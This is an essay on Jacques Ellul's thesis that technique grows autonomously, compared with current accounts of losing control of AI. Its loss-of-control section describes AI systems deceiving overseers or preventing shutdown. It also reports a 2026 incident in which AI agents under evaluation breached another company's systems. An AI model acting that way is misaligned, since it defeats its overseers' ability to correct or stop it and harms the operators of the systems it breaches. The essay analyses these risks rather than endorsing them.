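# Jacques Ellul's autonomous technique and the fear of losing control of AI

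## What Ellul meant by technique, and what losing control of AI means

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French sociologist and lay theologian who argued that modern technique, his word for the whole body of efficient methods, grows by itself and no longer serves ends that people have chosen for it. He made this argument in *The Technological Society* (1954), which is as much about offices, armies and schools as about machines. Writers on artificial intelligence have returned to the book because the fear of losing control of AI sounds similar. Losing control can mean that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in a way they cannot correct or stop. It can also mean that people can no longer direct technological development as a whole, even if every machine works as its operators intend, and this second loss was Ellul's subject.

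### Life, books and American readers

Ellul came from Bordeaux and taught the history of institutions in its law faculty. He held degrees in sociology, law and the history of law, according to the jacket of the 1964 American edition of *The Technological Society*, and was a leader in the French Resistance before he took part in Bordeaux politics. He was a Protestant, and his translator, John Wilkinson, thought this faith explained why Ellul bore witness to the technological society and offered no programme for reforming it. Ellul was also a close reader of Marx. In the 1954 book he shared Marx's interest in the material basis of society but did not blame capitalism: "Capitalism did not create our world; the machine did." He returned to the subject in *The Technological System* (1977, in English 1980), which treats techniques as a system linked by information, and in *The Technological Bluff*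 (1988), on the inflated promises that surround new technology.

The French original attracted little attention. American interest in the book began in 1961 at the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a research institute in Santa Barbara, California. Robert Hutchins and Scott Buchanan of the Center asked the novelist Aldous Huxley which European works on technology he admired, and Huxley recommended Ellul's above all. The publisher Alfred A. Knopf, who tells the story in a note to the English edition, could not get through Ellul's French and relied on the judgment of Buchanan and of Robert K. Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University. Knopf called the project "Knopf's folly". Wilkinson, who was on the Center's staff, translated the book.

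The English translation of Ellul's *The Technological Society* appeared in 1964 with a foreword by Robert Merton, who recommended the book with reservations. Merton found it less penetrating than Thorstein Veblen's work on engineers and the price system, and thought Ellul handled historical evidence with less assurance than the American historian Lewis Mumford did. "We need not agree with Ellul to learn from him," Merton wrote. He took Ellul's essential point to be that technique affects society without a plan: "no one wills it or arranges that it be so".

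### The definition of technique

Ellul defines technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", at a given stage of development and in every field of human activity. By "totality" he means what particular techniques, such as a surgeon's or an accountant's, add up to. "Absolute" refers to how people compare methods. A farmer choosing between two ploughs takes the better one, whereas the modern specialist tries to calculate the best method there is and lets the calculation settle the choice.

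People have always had methods, so Ellul had to say what is new. He distinguishes the technical operation, which is any act that follows a method to reach an end, from the technical phenomenon. Splintering a flint is a technical operation, and so is programming a computer. The technical phenomenon appears when people apply reason and consciousness to such operations. By reasoning, they see that they need not do things as their parents did, so they devise more means, then compare the results and keep only the most efficient. Because they are conscious of the advantages, they try the same approach in fields that they used to leave to chance or instinct. Ellul illustrates the difference with a sword whose form a swordsmith in Bechuanaland, now Botswana, arrived at without calculation. The French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan was doing a different kind of work when he tabulated the efficiency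 of Zulu weapons by modern standards, even if his figures showed the old form to be a good one.

The definition applies whether or not the end is worthwhile. Ellul's examples of activities that have a technique include shaving, the Normandy landings, and the cremation of thousands of deportees.

Ellul arrived at his definition by criticising narrower ones. The economist Jean Fourastié had identified technical progress with growth in output from a fixed quantity of labour or raw material. Ellul objected that surgery and the hydrogen bomb are products of very advanced technique but have nothing to do with productivity. The sociologist Marcel Mauss had described technique as a group of organised, traditional and mostly manual actions that lead to a known end. Ellul accepted "organised" but disputed most of the rest. He argued that drawing up an economic plan takes no manual act, and that modern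 methods rest on earlier technical procedures, whereas older ones rested on custom. He also doubted that the end is always known, since the final result of a servo-mechanism, a machine that adjusts itself as it runs, is hard to predict.

Ellul considered it a serious mistake to equate technique with machines, as most people do. He granted that technique began with the machine and that the machine is still its purest example. But nineteenth-century society was not made for the machine, and its sudden arrival led to slums, noise and dehumanised factories. In his account, technique then rearranged society so that both machines and people could fit into it. This required economic methods, from the division of labour to national planning, and methods of organising firms, states, armies and police. It also required what Ellul calls human techniques, such as medicine, vocational guidance and propaganda,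 in which people themselves are the material.

Administration is perhaps the clearest case. Administrators who work by technique try to anticipate every difficulty and write the answer into a standard procedure. Their office then depends on its instructions much more than on the intelligence of its staff, and it need not use any machines. The historian Arnold Toynbee had seen this growth of organisation as a new age that would follow the technical age and make up for its faults. Ellul replied that organisation was itself technique, applied to social life, and that it would add to the problems machines had created. Propaganda is also technique, because it applies psychology and sociology methodically to get a result chosen in advance.

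Ellul also rejected the common view that technique is applied science. He wrote that this was true only of the physical sciences in the nineteenth century. The steam engine came out of trial and error, and the scientific explanation followed two centuries later. In other cases scientific progress depended on technique. Michael Faraday knew the latest discoveries about the constitution of matter, but could not form precise theories because nobody could yet produce a good vacuum. By the 1950s research needed so much equipment, money and staff that Ellul thought the relationship had completely reversed, and that "science has become an instrument of technique".

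The English translations make some of this less clear. The French title, *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*, means roughly "technique, or the stake of the century". Wilkinson kept "technique" in most of the text but put "technological" in the title, and the 1964 edition uses "technology" in several sentences of its last chapter. The 1980 translation of *The Technological System* regularly uses "technology" for Ellul's word, so its readers can easily think he means only devices when he also means filing systems, personnel tests and advertising. Ellul had warned in his note to English readers that "technology" suggests an isolated fact in society, whereas technique affects every part of modern life.

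### Traditional and modern technique

Ellul argues that technique had a small place in every society before the eighteenth century. People applied methods to production, consumption, war and magic, but avoided spending much time on any of them. He counts magic as a technique because its fixed rites aim at a definite result. People had few tools and made up for poor ones with skill. Each culture shaped its own tools and legal procedures, which seldom spread beyond it. Roman law stopped at the borders of the empire, for example, whereas Turkey and Japan later adopted the Napoleonic code. Efficiency was one consideration among several. The great sword of Swiss soldiers in the sixteenth century had at least nine forms, which Ellul attributes to the smiths' taste rather than to any technical inquiry.

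Because technique stayed within these bounds, a person could do without much of it. A Roman could retire to the country or become a hermit, and the state had little power to bring him back. Whole societies could also refrain from using technique. Ellul believed that the Greeks of the fifth century BC could have put their science to practical use but did not want to, because they valued balance and self-control.

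In his view, none of these limits survives in the modern world. Technique now extends to every activity and covers the whole earth, and it passes from one country to another as a physical object does. He names two characteristics that he thinks everyone has noticed. One is rationality, in which standards and norms replace spontaneity and personal invention. The other is artificiality, because technique replaces the natural environment with its own. He gives far more space to characteristics that he thought other writers had neglected. These include self-augmentation, meaning that technique grows out of the problems and openings each advance creates, and autonomy, its independence of economic, political and moral direction.

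Ellul admitted that he could not explain the burst of invention in the later eighteenth century; "the ultimate reason escapes us", he wrote. But he thought he could explain why European societies took up the inventions on such a scale, when the Greeks had left theirs unused and nobody had built most of Leonardo's. He pointed to five conditions that coincided around 1800.

The first condition was long technical experience: from about 1000 to 1750, Europeans accumulated tools and experiments, with no break in their civilisation to cause their loss. The second was population growth, because it created needs that only new methods could meet and supplied workers and customers. The third was an economy stable enough to give research definite objects and fluid enough to absorb its results.

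The fourth condition, which Ellul called possibly the most decisive, was the plasticity of society. By this he meant the collapse of old taboos and of the groups that had stood between the individual and the state. The French Revolution attacked the guilds, the communes and the religious orders, and its laws on divorce and inheritance weakened the family. In England the enclosure of common land, which he dated from 1730, broke up peasant communities and sent their members to the towns. People who had lost these ties could no longer resist being moved to wherever industry needed workers.

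The fifth was what he calls a clear technical intention, meaning that a whole society came to want technique consciously. Self-interest was the main cause. The French state discovered that technique gave it power over its enemies, and the middle class that it was profitable. James Watt had perfected his steam engine but was already ruined when the businessman Matthew Boulton saw its commercial potential. Workers resisted longer, and in 1848 some still demanded the suppression of machinery. Ellul credits Marx with winning them over by teaching that the fault lay with the masters and that technical progress would itself bring capitalism down. Between 1850 and 1914, shorter hours, better housing and public transport seemed to prove him right. Ellul relies on other scholars for most of this history, which he presents as background to an analysis of the present.

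### Two meanings of losing control of AI

In AI safety, "loss of control" usually refers to machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of an assessment that independent experts write for governments, uses the term for scenarios in which at least one general-purpose AI system runs "outside of anyone's control" and recovering control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described the last part as "no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, three conditions must hold. The system must be capable of undermining human control, for instance by deceiving its overseers or preventing a shutdown. It must have a propensity to use that capability, because somebody designed it to or because training left it with goals its developers did not intend. And people must have deployed it where it has the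 access and opportunity to do harm.

The report, published in February 2026, concluded that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low for loss of control. In September 2026 a United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examined an incident from that summer in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system.

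The Panel defines loss of control as the point at which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a similar definition from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Both definitions are easier to meet than the Safety Report's. An episode that operators ended after a struggle could meet the Panel's definition, but it would meet the Report's only if regaining control had been extremely costly.

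The 2026 Safety Report distinguishes active from passive loss of control only in a footnote. Its section on loss of control deals with the active kind, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. In the passive kind, broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance on it in decision-making or other important functions of society. The report covers part of this under risks to human autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds two causes of passive loss, competitive pressure and strong trust in the decisions of AI systems. It also concentrates on active loss, arguing that recovery is much harder when a system resists correction.

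The 2026 Safety Report gives a small example of over-reliance. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. The result concerns one skill in one setting, which is far from a society losing control, but it shows how dependence can grow while the equipment works as intended.

Losing control of a machine and losing control as a society can therefore happen separately. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that people hold control at different levels, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A laboratory might lose control of an agent for an afternoon while the government keeps the power to close the laboratory. Conversely, every agent might obey its owner while no government or public can change the overall direction of AI development. Some official work on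 AI has begun to acknowledge that possibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions "systemic loss of control risks" among the subjects of recent research.

Passive loss of control, as AI researchers define it, is still narrower than loss of control by a society, because it requires that people have come to rely on AI systems for decisions or other important functions. A society could lose control of technology while people still made every decision, if each firm, ministry and laboratory had its own good reasons for adopting the next method and nobody could decide for all of them. Ellul described such a society in 1954, before there were AI systems to hand decisions to.

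## Why Ellul thought technique grows by itself

Ellul argued that nobody directs technical growth in the second chapter of *The Technological Society*. He did not write the argument as a formal proof, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Once people have calculated which method is the most efficient, they have nothing left to choose.
2. Every technique creates problems that only more technique can solve.
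3. Techniques combine with one another, so technical progress speeds up, and within one civilisation it does not reverse.
4. Techniques form a whole, so nobody can keep the good uses and discard the bad ones.

If all four premises hold, technique will keep growing whether or not anyone wants the result. Although Ellul often writes as if technique made the choices, he does not literally mean that it exists apart from the people and machines that carry it out, as Heystee (2023) points out in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*. The premises are claims about how people behave, so evidence can count for or against them.

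### The argument step by step

Ellul called the absence of choice automatism. He argued that once engineers have measured the results of two methods, preferring the better one is no more a personal decision than finding that 4 is greater than 3. The person choosing is only "a device for recording effects and results", and a machine could do the same. He argued separately that people who keep to a traditional or moral way of doing things will lose to competitors who use the technical way. A government that faces hostile propaganda, for example, gains nothing by educating the public and has to produce propaganda of its own. This argument from competition is the stronger of the two, because rivalry can force a method even on people who would rather not use it.

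Ellul used the waste-disposal unit in a kitchen sink to show how technique creates work for more technique. The unit makes housework easier but sends refuse into the rivers, so towns need new ways to purify their water. The bacteria that break down the refuse use a lot of oxygen, so someone must then find a way to put it back. The textile industry had gone through a similar sequence. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers use more yarn than spinners could supply. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny ended that shortage but produced more yarn than the weavers could handle, until Edmund Cartwright built his loom. Ellul thought that individual inventors hardly mattered, since anyone with the right training could take the next step. He noted that by 1939 researchers in five countries had reached almost the same point in atomic physics.

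Techniques also spread and combine. The internal-combustion engine made both the car and the submarine possible. Operational research began as a way to make military decisions, and managers soon applied it to decisions of every kind. Ellul concluded that technical progress tends to follow a geometric progression. The number of possible combinations does increase faster than the number of techniques. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. If combinations of any size count, the number roughly doubles with each new technique. But most combinations are useless, and Ellul did not measure how fast the useful ones increase. He did say that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half, which would be about a 33,000-fold increase. But somebody had to pay them, so the increase does not prove that technique grew without outside support.

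Ellul accepted that a particular technique can stall, and that people may abandon one that does harm. But he thought that they replace it with another, and that a civilisation loses technical procedures only when it collapses.

Ellul's main example of the unity of techniques is the atomic bomb. He granted that the state paid for atomic research because of the war and directed it towards a weapon. But he argued that without that money, all atomic research would have stopped, including the peaceful kind. He also argued that researchers who continued had to develop the bomb first because it was the simplest application. A power station posed all the same problems and several more.

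The history does not quite support this. Enrico Fermi's group started a reactor in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb exploded, and the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb came from reactors. So nobody had to build a bomb to learn how to control a chain reaction. The same facts do support Ellul's narrower point that one body of knowledge served both purposes. But he still needed to show that people who had this knowledge could not have declined to make the weapon. He came closer to asserting this than arguing for it. He relied on what he called the principal law of the age, that people use every technique as soon as it is available, and on the French politician Jacques Soustelle's remark about the bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary."

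Ellul was more convincing about side effects. The insecticide DDT was supposed to be harmless to warm-blooded animals, but in 1951 researchers noted that it became a poison when dissolved in fat. Calves developed rickets from the milk of treated cows. Nobody had misused DDT. The same spraying caused both the benefit and the harm, and people learned of the harm only after they had adopted the technique.

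### A current example from cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made the discovery while testing unreleased AI models. They decided to switch earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027, to newer standards that cryptographers had designed to withstand quantum computers.

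Ellul (1980) himself used codes as an example in *The Technological System*. Soldiers acquired a machine for encoding texts, and their opponents gradually perfected decoding by working out how the machine operated. He compared this with the old contest between the breastplate and the projectile, in which every improvement on one side provokes an improvement on the other.

The announcement fits his claim about problems well. Businesses and governments moved their affairs onto open networks and needed cryptography to protect them. AI developers then built models good enough at mathematics to find flaws in that cryptography, and the remedy is better cryptography, since banks can hardly go back to paper. Techniques also combined, since standards meant to resist quantum computers now help against a different threat. The discovery will also be hard to reverse. Both companies are withholding their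 methods, but if two could find such weaknesses separately, a third may do so too.

The example fits automatism less well. An engineer who learns that a cipher is weak has little reason to keep it, but people still had to decide whom to tell, what to publish and how soon to switch. The companies told the US government first and named no algorithms. These decisions also matter for the unity of techniques. The same mathematics can help a defender repair a cipher and a thief read private messages, as Ellul would have expected, yet the companies kept it from thieves at least for a while. The sequence of events also doesn't explain why anyone built such capable models. Ellul's critics look to people's goals and interests for an explanation.

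### Efficiency and the choice of a goal

A method is efficient only for a particular goal and a particular list of costs, and somebody has to choose both before calculating. Wha-Chul Son, a philosopher at Handong Global University in South Korea, discusses this objection in a chapter of *Jacques Ellul and the Technological Society in the 21st Century* (2013), edited by Helena Jerónimo, José Luís Garcia and Carl Mitcham. Whether a smartphone is efficient depends on whether the time its owner spends downloading applications counts as a cost. An engineer can call either a nuclear power station or a regional solar network efficient by choosing what to include. Ellul compared choosing the most efficient method to recognizing that 4 is greater than 3, but this comparison works only after someone has decided what to count.

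Son also reports a historical objection from Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who studied how social groups shaped the bicycle. An early design with a huge front wheel failed to become the standard because the group that prevailed cared more about safety than speed, so the outcome depended on whose goal counted. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg concludes more generally that "efficiency does not explain success; success explains efficiency". In his view, people call a design efficient because it has already succeeded.

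Some of Ellul's own examples support his critics. He mentions industrialists who concentrated their plants as far as possible, then began to disperse them because concentration had proved less efficient "from another point of view". Ellul still saw this as technique improving itself, but no calculation can determine which point of view to take. He also says that the results of a technique are "obvious, and indisputable", and later that nobody can ever foresee all its consequences. Both statements can be true only if people calculate the immediate yield and ignore everything else, which is itself a major choice. Planters in Brazil made that choice when they cleared forests for sugar cane, and the soil washed away.

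By 1977 Ellul had softened his position. He now accepted that people usually face several technical possibilities at the start, but argued that experience then narrows them down. The United States had chosen enriched uranium for its reactors, while France and Britain chose natural uranium because they wanted plutonium for bombs. Ellul wrote that, after much expense, France and Britain had to admit that only enriched uranium was usable. This version is more plausible because people choose first and then correct their choices based on the results. But Canada has generated electricity from natural uranium for decades, using heavy water in its reactors, so more than one option proved workable.

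Son defends Ellul by reading him as saying that people in a technological society do not always pursue efficiency, but justify everything in its name. They accept a device once someone has called it efficient, and the vagueness of the word makes this easier. The bicycle study doesn't contradict this reading, because Son's claim is about how people defend a design, not why it won. But the defence concedes a lot, since appeals to efficiency would explain why so few people object to new techniques but not who selects them.

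These objections are weaker against the argument from competition, because an army can tell that it is losing without a universal measure of efficiency. But armies and firms compete because they want something, which suggests that their interests make technique grow.

### Interests and the growth of technique

The economist Benjamin Coriat made the Marxist version of this objection in *Science, technique et capital* (1976), which Ellul answered at length the following year. As Ellul reports the argument, capitalists choose to adopt a technique only if it increases surplus value, meaning what workers produce beyond the value of their wages, or strengthens control over the workers. Technique would then grow because it serves capital.

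Ellul replied that workers were no more dominated than they had been a century earlier, and that modern techniques were removing their labour from production altogether. He also pointed to the Soviet Union, where technology had the same structure and effects as in the West. Coriat answered that the Soviet Union was not socialist, which Ellul considered an evasion. The Soviet case is good evidence that technique can grow without private profit, but much weaker evidence that it can grow without anyone's interests driving it, because the Soviet state wanted military power and prestige.

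Ellul had already written in 1954 that a technique must bring money, prestige or force, depending on the regime, and that without such motives "there would be no money for technical research and there would be no technique". In his history of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, he likewise concludes that special interest "was and is the great motive force" that leads societies to want technique. The words "and is" make it hard to read this as a claim only about the origin of modern technique. Yet in the same chapter as his four premises, Ellul also says that economic and social conditions no longer determine technical progress and that the preceding technical situation "alone is determinative". Read literally, these statements contradict each other.

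*The Technological System* offers a way to reconcile them. Ellul writes that the economy can be a means, a condition or an obstacle for technical progress but never determines it, and he compares technical growth to a market. Buyers and sellers pursue their own interests and nobody sets out to create the market, yet it follows laws that none of them chose. In the same way, people's interests could motivate technical work, while existing technique determines what they can do next. This removes the contradiction but weakens the thesis. Technique would grow by itself only in the sense that nobody directs the whole, and its growth would still depend on people wanting what it brings them.

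Ellul resisted that conclusion when he discussed research budgets. Research and development had risen from 2.4% of the American federal budget in 1948 to 12.6% in 1965, and then funding stagnated and fell. Some scientists feared for space and nuclear research, and Ellul answered that growth would resume in another field. But almost nothing could refute this answer, because rising budgets would confirm self-augmentation and so would a cut, as long as some other technique grew afterwards.

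### AI research and the money behind it

AI that improves AI comes closer to self-augmentation than the shuttle and the loom did, because the AI does some of the inventing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. Each model was given eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an AI chip, and had to finish within 120 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

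The main measure is the compute multiplier, the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled at a steady rate of about every 14.6 months throughout.

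These results support Ellul's claim that technique can speed up its own growth, at least on problems with quick and clear feedback. They also fit his view that most innovation combines existing elements. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human submissions contained none either, and 72% of them combined known methods.

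But people chose the problems and defined success. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to make the drop statistically significant. The multiplier also only scales the effect of existing computing power. Doubling it has the same effect as doubling that power, but somebody still has to buy the chips.

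Companies are buying AI chips on a very large scale. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. This is strong evidence that the growth of AI depends on deliberate decisions by people who expect to gain from it. Better AI researchers may encourage such decisions by making each chip more productive, but people still make them.

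Ellul would have replied that competition between firms or nations brings about growth that nobody wants for its own sake. Total spending doesn't show whether he is right, since a company would sign the same leases whether it expected a profit or feared its rivals. How companies respond to disappointing returns would be more informative. If they are spending mainly for profit, they should cut back even while their rivals continue, whereas companies driven mainly by rivalry will keep spending through the losses for as long as anyone will lend them the money.

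## Whether anyone can direct or stop technique

Ellul called technique autonomous because he thought that people who control money, law or moral opinion can delay or distort its development but cannot set its course. He thought this was true even though firms and governments may supply the motives for technical growth. *The Technological System* gives the fullest account of this autonomy, partly because some readers of the earlier book had taken it to be absolute. Ellul compared it to the sovereignty of a state. A sovereign state has to reckon with its neighbours, but unlike a colony it governs itself.

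### Economics, politics and morality

Ellul accepted that technical work can't continue without money. But he thought it was becoming less tied to profit, because firms and governments had come to regard basic research as essential even though nobody could calculate the return. He also thought that technical capacity mattered more than ideology. Peru had rich copper deposits at Cuajone that were very hard to mine, and in 1968 its government turned to the Soviet Union for help. Soviet experts studied the site and advised Peru to give the work to the Americans, who alone had the technology. An American company opened the mine in 1976. Peru had little choice about whom to hire, but the episode doesn't show that it had to mine the copper, and Ellul himself says that a country in this position can leave its riches in the ground.

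Ellul acknowledges that governments intervene in technical matters all the time, but he argues that technicians prepare the decisions. Soviet planners, for example, had come to accept that scientific forecasting must precede the plan, so experts had settled what was possible and useful before any politician chose. Governments also want power, so they favour the techniques that increase it. Japan's trade ministry backed computing, nuclear energy and space, and showed no interest in small-scale technology. When politicians overrule technicians for purely political reasons, Ellul says, the result is generally disastrous.

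Ellul did not expect voters to do better at directing technique. A French scientist, R. Lattès, had listed seven questions that citizens should be able to answer before they judge energy policy. Ellul replied that energy was only one of dozens of such issues, and that leading scientists contradicted one another about nuclear power, so citizens who read more would be less able to decide. Other writers, including the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, wanted the state to take control of technique. Ellul answered that only technicians could staff a state capable of this, and that the remedy would therefore give more power to the people it was supposed to restrain.

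Some of Ellul's evidence damages his own case. If the leading scientists disagree about nuclear power, their advice cannot settle what a government does, so ministers have to choose between them on other grounds. Ellul also lists decisions he thinks governments got wrong, such as preferring oil to coal for heating. But a government that commits a country to oil is directing technique, whether or not it chose well.

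Ellul argues that technicians do not aim at a moral ideal, do not accept moral judgments of their work and will not stop it for moral reasons. He says the public comes to treat whatever is technical as legitimate, and that people eventually take their morals from technical work, admiring precision, seriousness and above all hard work. His evidence includes a 1961 survey of students at France's elite scientific colleges. Almost all of them saw no value in philosophy, and they thought the study of French useful only for writing reports and describing experiments. Their opinions of two school subjects are weak evidence of whether they would have refused a job on moral grounds.

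Medicine is a more awkward example for Ellul, because French courts barred doctors from some experiments even when the patient had consented. Doctors complained that the law was holding back progress, and they wanted the power to decide when to experiment on patients. Ellul rightly took the complaint as a sign of how technicians think.

### The absence of feedback

Ellul could concede many such limits and still maintain that nobody directs technique as a whole, because it lacks feedback, by which he meant correcting a system at the source of an error. If a room is too hot, a thermostat that turns down the furnace is feedback, whereas opening a window leaves the furnace burning. Ellul thought technical societies nearly always deal with the effects of an error and leave its source alone. French builders had put up the same kind of housing for twenty years, to the most economical standards,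 although everyone could see it was bad for the people who lived there. Ellul also quoted the environmentalist Edward Goldsmith, who observed that farmers who start using chemical fertiliser have to continue, and that a country which fights malaria with DDT has to spray every year.

Technique is difficult to correct at its source because its worst effects appear outside technical work, in family life or in people's moral judgment, where engineers have few instruments. Somebody has to notice the harm, describe it in a form technicians can use and bring it back to where the process begins. Members of traditional societies could judge a new practice against a shared religion and customs, but in Ellul's view modern societies have nothing comparable. Computers could record much of the information, but a person would still have to connect the harm to its source, and that person has grown up inside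 the system and tends to judge by its standards. Ellul did not call the situation hopeless, but he wrote that changing course would take "a tremendous effort" and that people would first have to stop thinking of technique as a neutral tool.

Ellul also distinguished problems that more technique can probably solve from those it cannot, a distinction he took from the sociologist John Boli-Bennett. Pollution, unemployment and population growth are in the first group because people can state them in technical terms. Ever-increasing complexity and the loss of natural rhythms and spontaneity are among the problems it cannot solve, and people would have to go back and change the whole process to deal with them.

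Ellul's claim that technique lacks feedback is false for particular techniques. The United States banned nearly all domestic uses of DDT in 1972, and in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In both cases people traced the harm to its source and acted there. Chemists supplied substitutes, so Ellul could have said that technique as a whole had lost nothing. But people wanted the substitutes because they did less harm, which is the kind of correction his definition of feedback requires.

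Ellul's example of an operation that had to be "pushed to its end" is the Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. The British government wanted to cancel it in 1964, but the treaty with France had no provision for withdrawal, so the project continued. In the United States, Congress cut off funding for a competing airliner in 1971, while Boeing was building the prototypes. Both outcomes look more like the result of politics than of technical necessity. Ellul's claims about complexity and lost spontaneity are easier to defend, but partly because they are so vague. There is no agreed way to measure spontaneity, so nobody could tell whether a society had recovered it.

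### Technique as an abstraction

Ellul's description of a system that grows and does not correct itself led some readers to ask who was acting. Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English, heard Ellul's argument at a conference in 1962. He agreed with much of it but objected that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster" (Matlack, 2014, *Confronting the Technological Society*). The French philosopher Henri Lefebvre denied that there was a system. He saw only many separate techniques that people used for different purposes.

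Ellul admitted that no one ever observes the technological system, only people with instruments. He said he had left the people out on purpose, as the sociologist Max Weber had done in his study of bureaucracy. Weber had described an office's rules, but his critics visited real offices and found clerks with friendships, quarrels and ideas of their own. Ellul pointed out that these relationships make sense only in an office that has rules. Candidates for the civil service may find the entrance examination fair or humiliating, but the law sets it either way. In the same way, he wanted to describe "the canvas" on which people act. He wrote that the system itself "has no intention and no objective". He allowed for individual choices but rejected the view that they explain everything.

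This is a good answer to Ong. Ellul's comparison with physics is less successful. He says that a physicist ignores disturbances to find a law and puts them back afterwards. But a physicist can later calculate how much air resistance slows a falling ball. Ellul offers no way to estimate how far human decisions slow or divert technique, so his readers cannot tell whether those decisions are small disturbances or refute his theory.

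### Whether Ellul was a determinist

Critics usually call Ellul's position technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a course of its own and that this course shapes society. The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three ideas covered by the term in an essay for *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection edited by Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx. On the normative account, technology dominates society because people have let efficiency replace their moral and political standards. On the unintended consequences account, nobody controls the result of a new technology because nobody can foresee what it will do. The nomological account is much stricter, holding that the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one future course of social change.

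Bimber argued that only the nomological account deserves to be called determinism, and that a theory of history that met its conditions would be implausible. Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, replies that this definition describes a view "hardly anyone has ever advocated". Most writers whom critics call determinists claim only that technology shapes or limits what a society can do, not that the laws of nature fix its history.

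By Bimber's standard, Ellul was not a determinist. His argument best fits the normative account, with a good deal about unintended consequences added. In his foreword to the revised American edition of *The Technological Society*, he says explicitly that people today are no more determined than their ancestors were, but are determined by different things. He names three events that would falsify his forecast: a general war that destroyed technological society, an intervention by God, or a decision by enough people, once they understood the threat, to assert their freedom and upset the course of events. He meant the whole book to describe what would happen if none of these occurred, and he left them out of his analysis because he had no facts from which to predict them.

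The foreword shows that Ellul was not a fatalist, but it makes his forecast very hard to test. The forecast fits either outcome, since continued growth of technique would mean that people had not asserted themselves, and stopping it would mean that they had.

The historian Thomas Hughes made a more usable proposal in the same collection. According to *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the book on the technology blog The Frailest Thing, Hughes thought that social choices best explain a large technical system's early development, while determinism describes the system better as it matures and gathers what he called momentum. If so, whether people can change its course would depend largely on when they try.

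### Drift, reverse adaptation and competition

Two later writers kept the part of Ellul's thesis about society as a whole and gave up much of the rest. The American political theorist Langdon Winner was sympathetic to Ellul but wanted to describe more exactly how people lose control. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he uses "drift" to mean change that consists mostly of unintended consequences. Each engineer or firm may control its own project, but no one controls the combined result, and people adapt to it after it has arrived.

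Winner uses another idea, reverse adaptation, to explain why large organisations go on growing once their original task is done, which drift would not explain. In reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. Winner says the managers of a large technical system try to control its markets and influence the politicians who regulate it. They look for a mission that suits its capabilities, promote the needs it serves, and find or create a crisis that justifies its expansion. For instance, a space agency that has landed people on the Moon has the engineers, launch sites and budget for another great project, and its directors will look for one. Because identifiable people do these things, a historian can check whether they did them. The account does not require their motive to be efficiency.

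In *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2015) accepts that people can shape technologies in many ways, especially locally and in the short run, but argues that military and economic competition selects among them over longer periods. States and firms that adopt a more powerful technology, together with the institutions needed to use it, conquer or outsell those that don't, or frighten them into copying. This doesn't require anyone to believe in progress. Dafoe calls the theory military-economic adaptationism. It amounts to Ellul's argument from competition without the claim that calculation leaves people nothing to choose.

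It also implies that a society can refuse a useful technique as long as its rivals are weak or far away. Japan is the usual example. After its civil wars ended in the early seventeenth century, its rulers allowed few firearms to be made and did little to improve them, and for more than two hundred years no enemy took advantage. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a generation Japan had a modern army.

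### Techniques that people stopped

Ellul wrote that a government that defies a technical imperative will eventually lose, but he did not say when, so any halt, however long, can count as a temporary exception. A fair test of his claim needs a standard fixed in advance. A halt should count against his claim if people gave up a technique that was available and useful to them, for reasons other than technical failure, and did not soon return to it.

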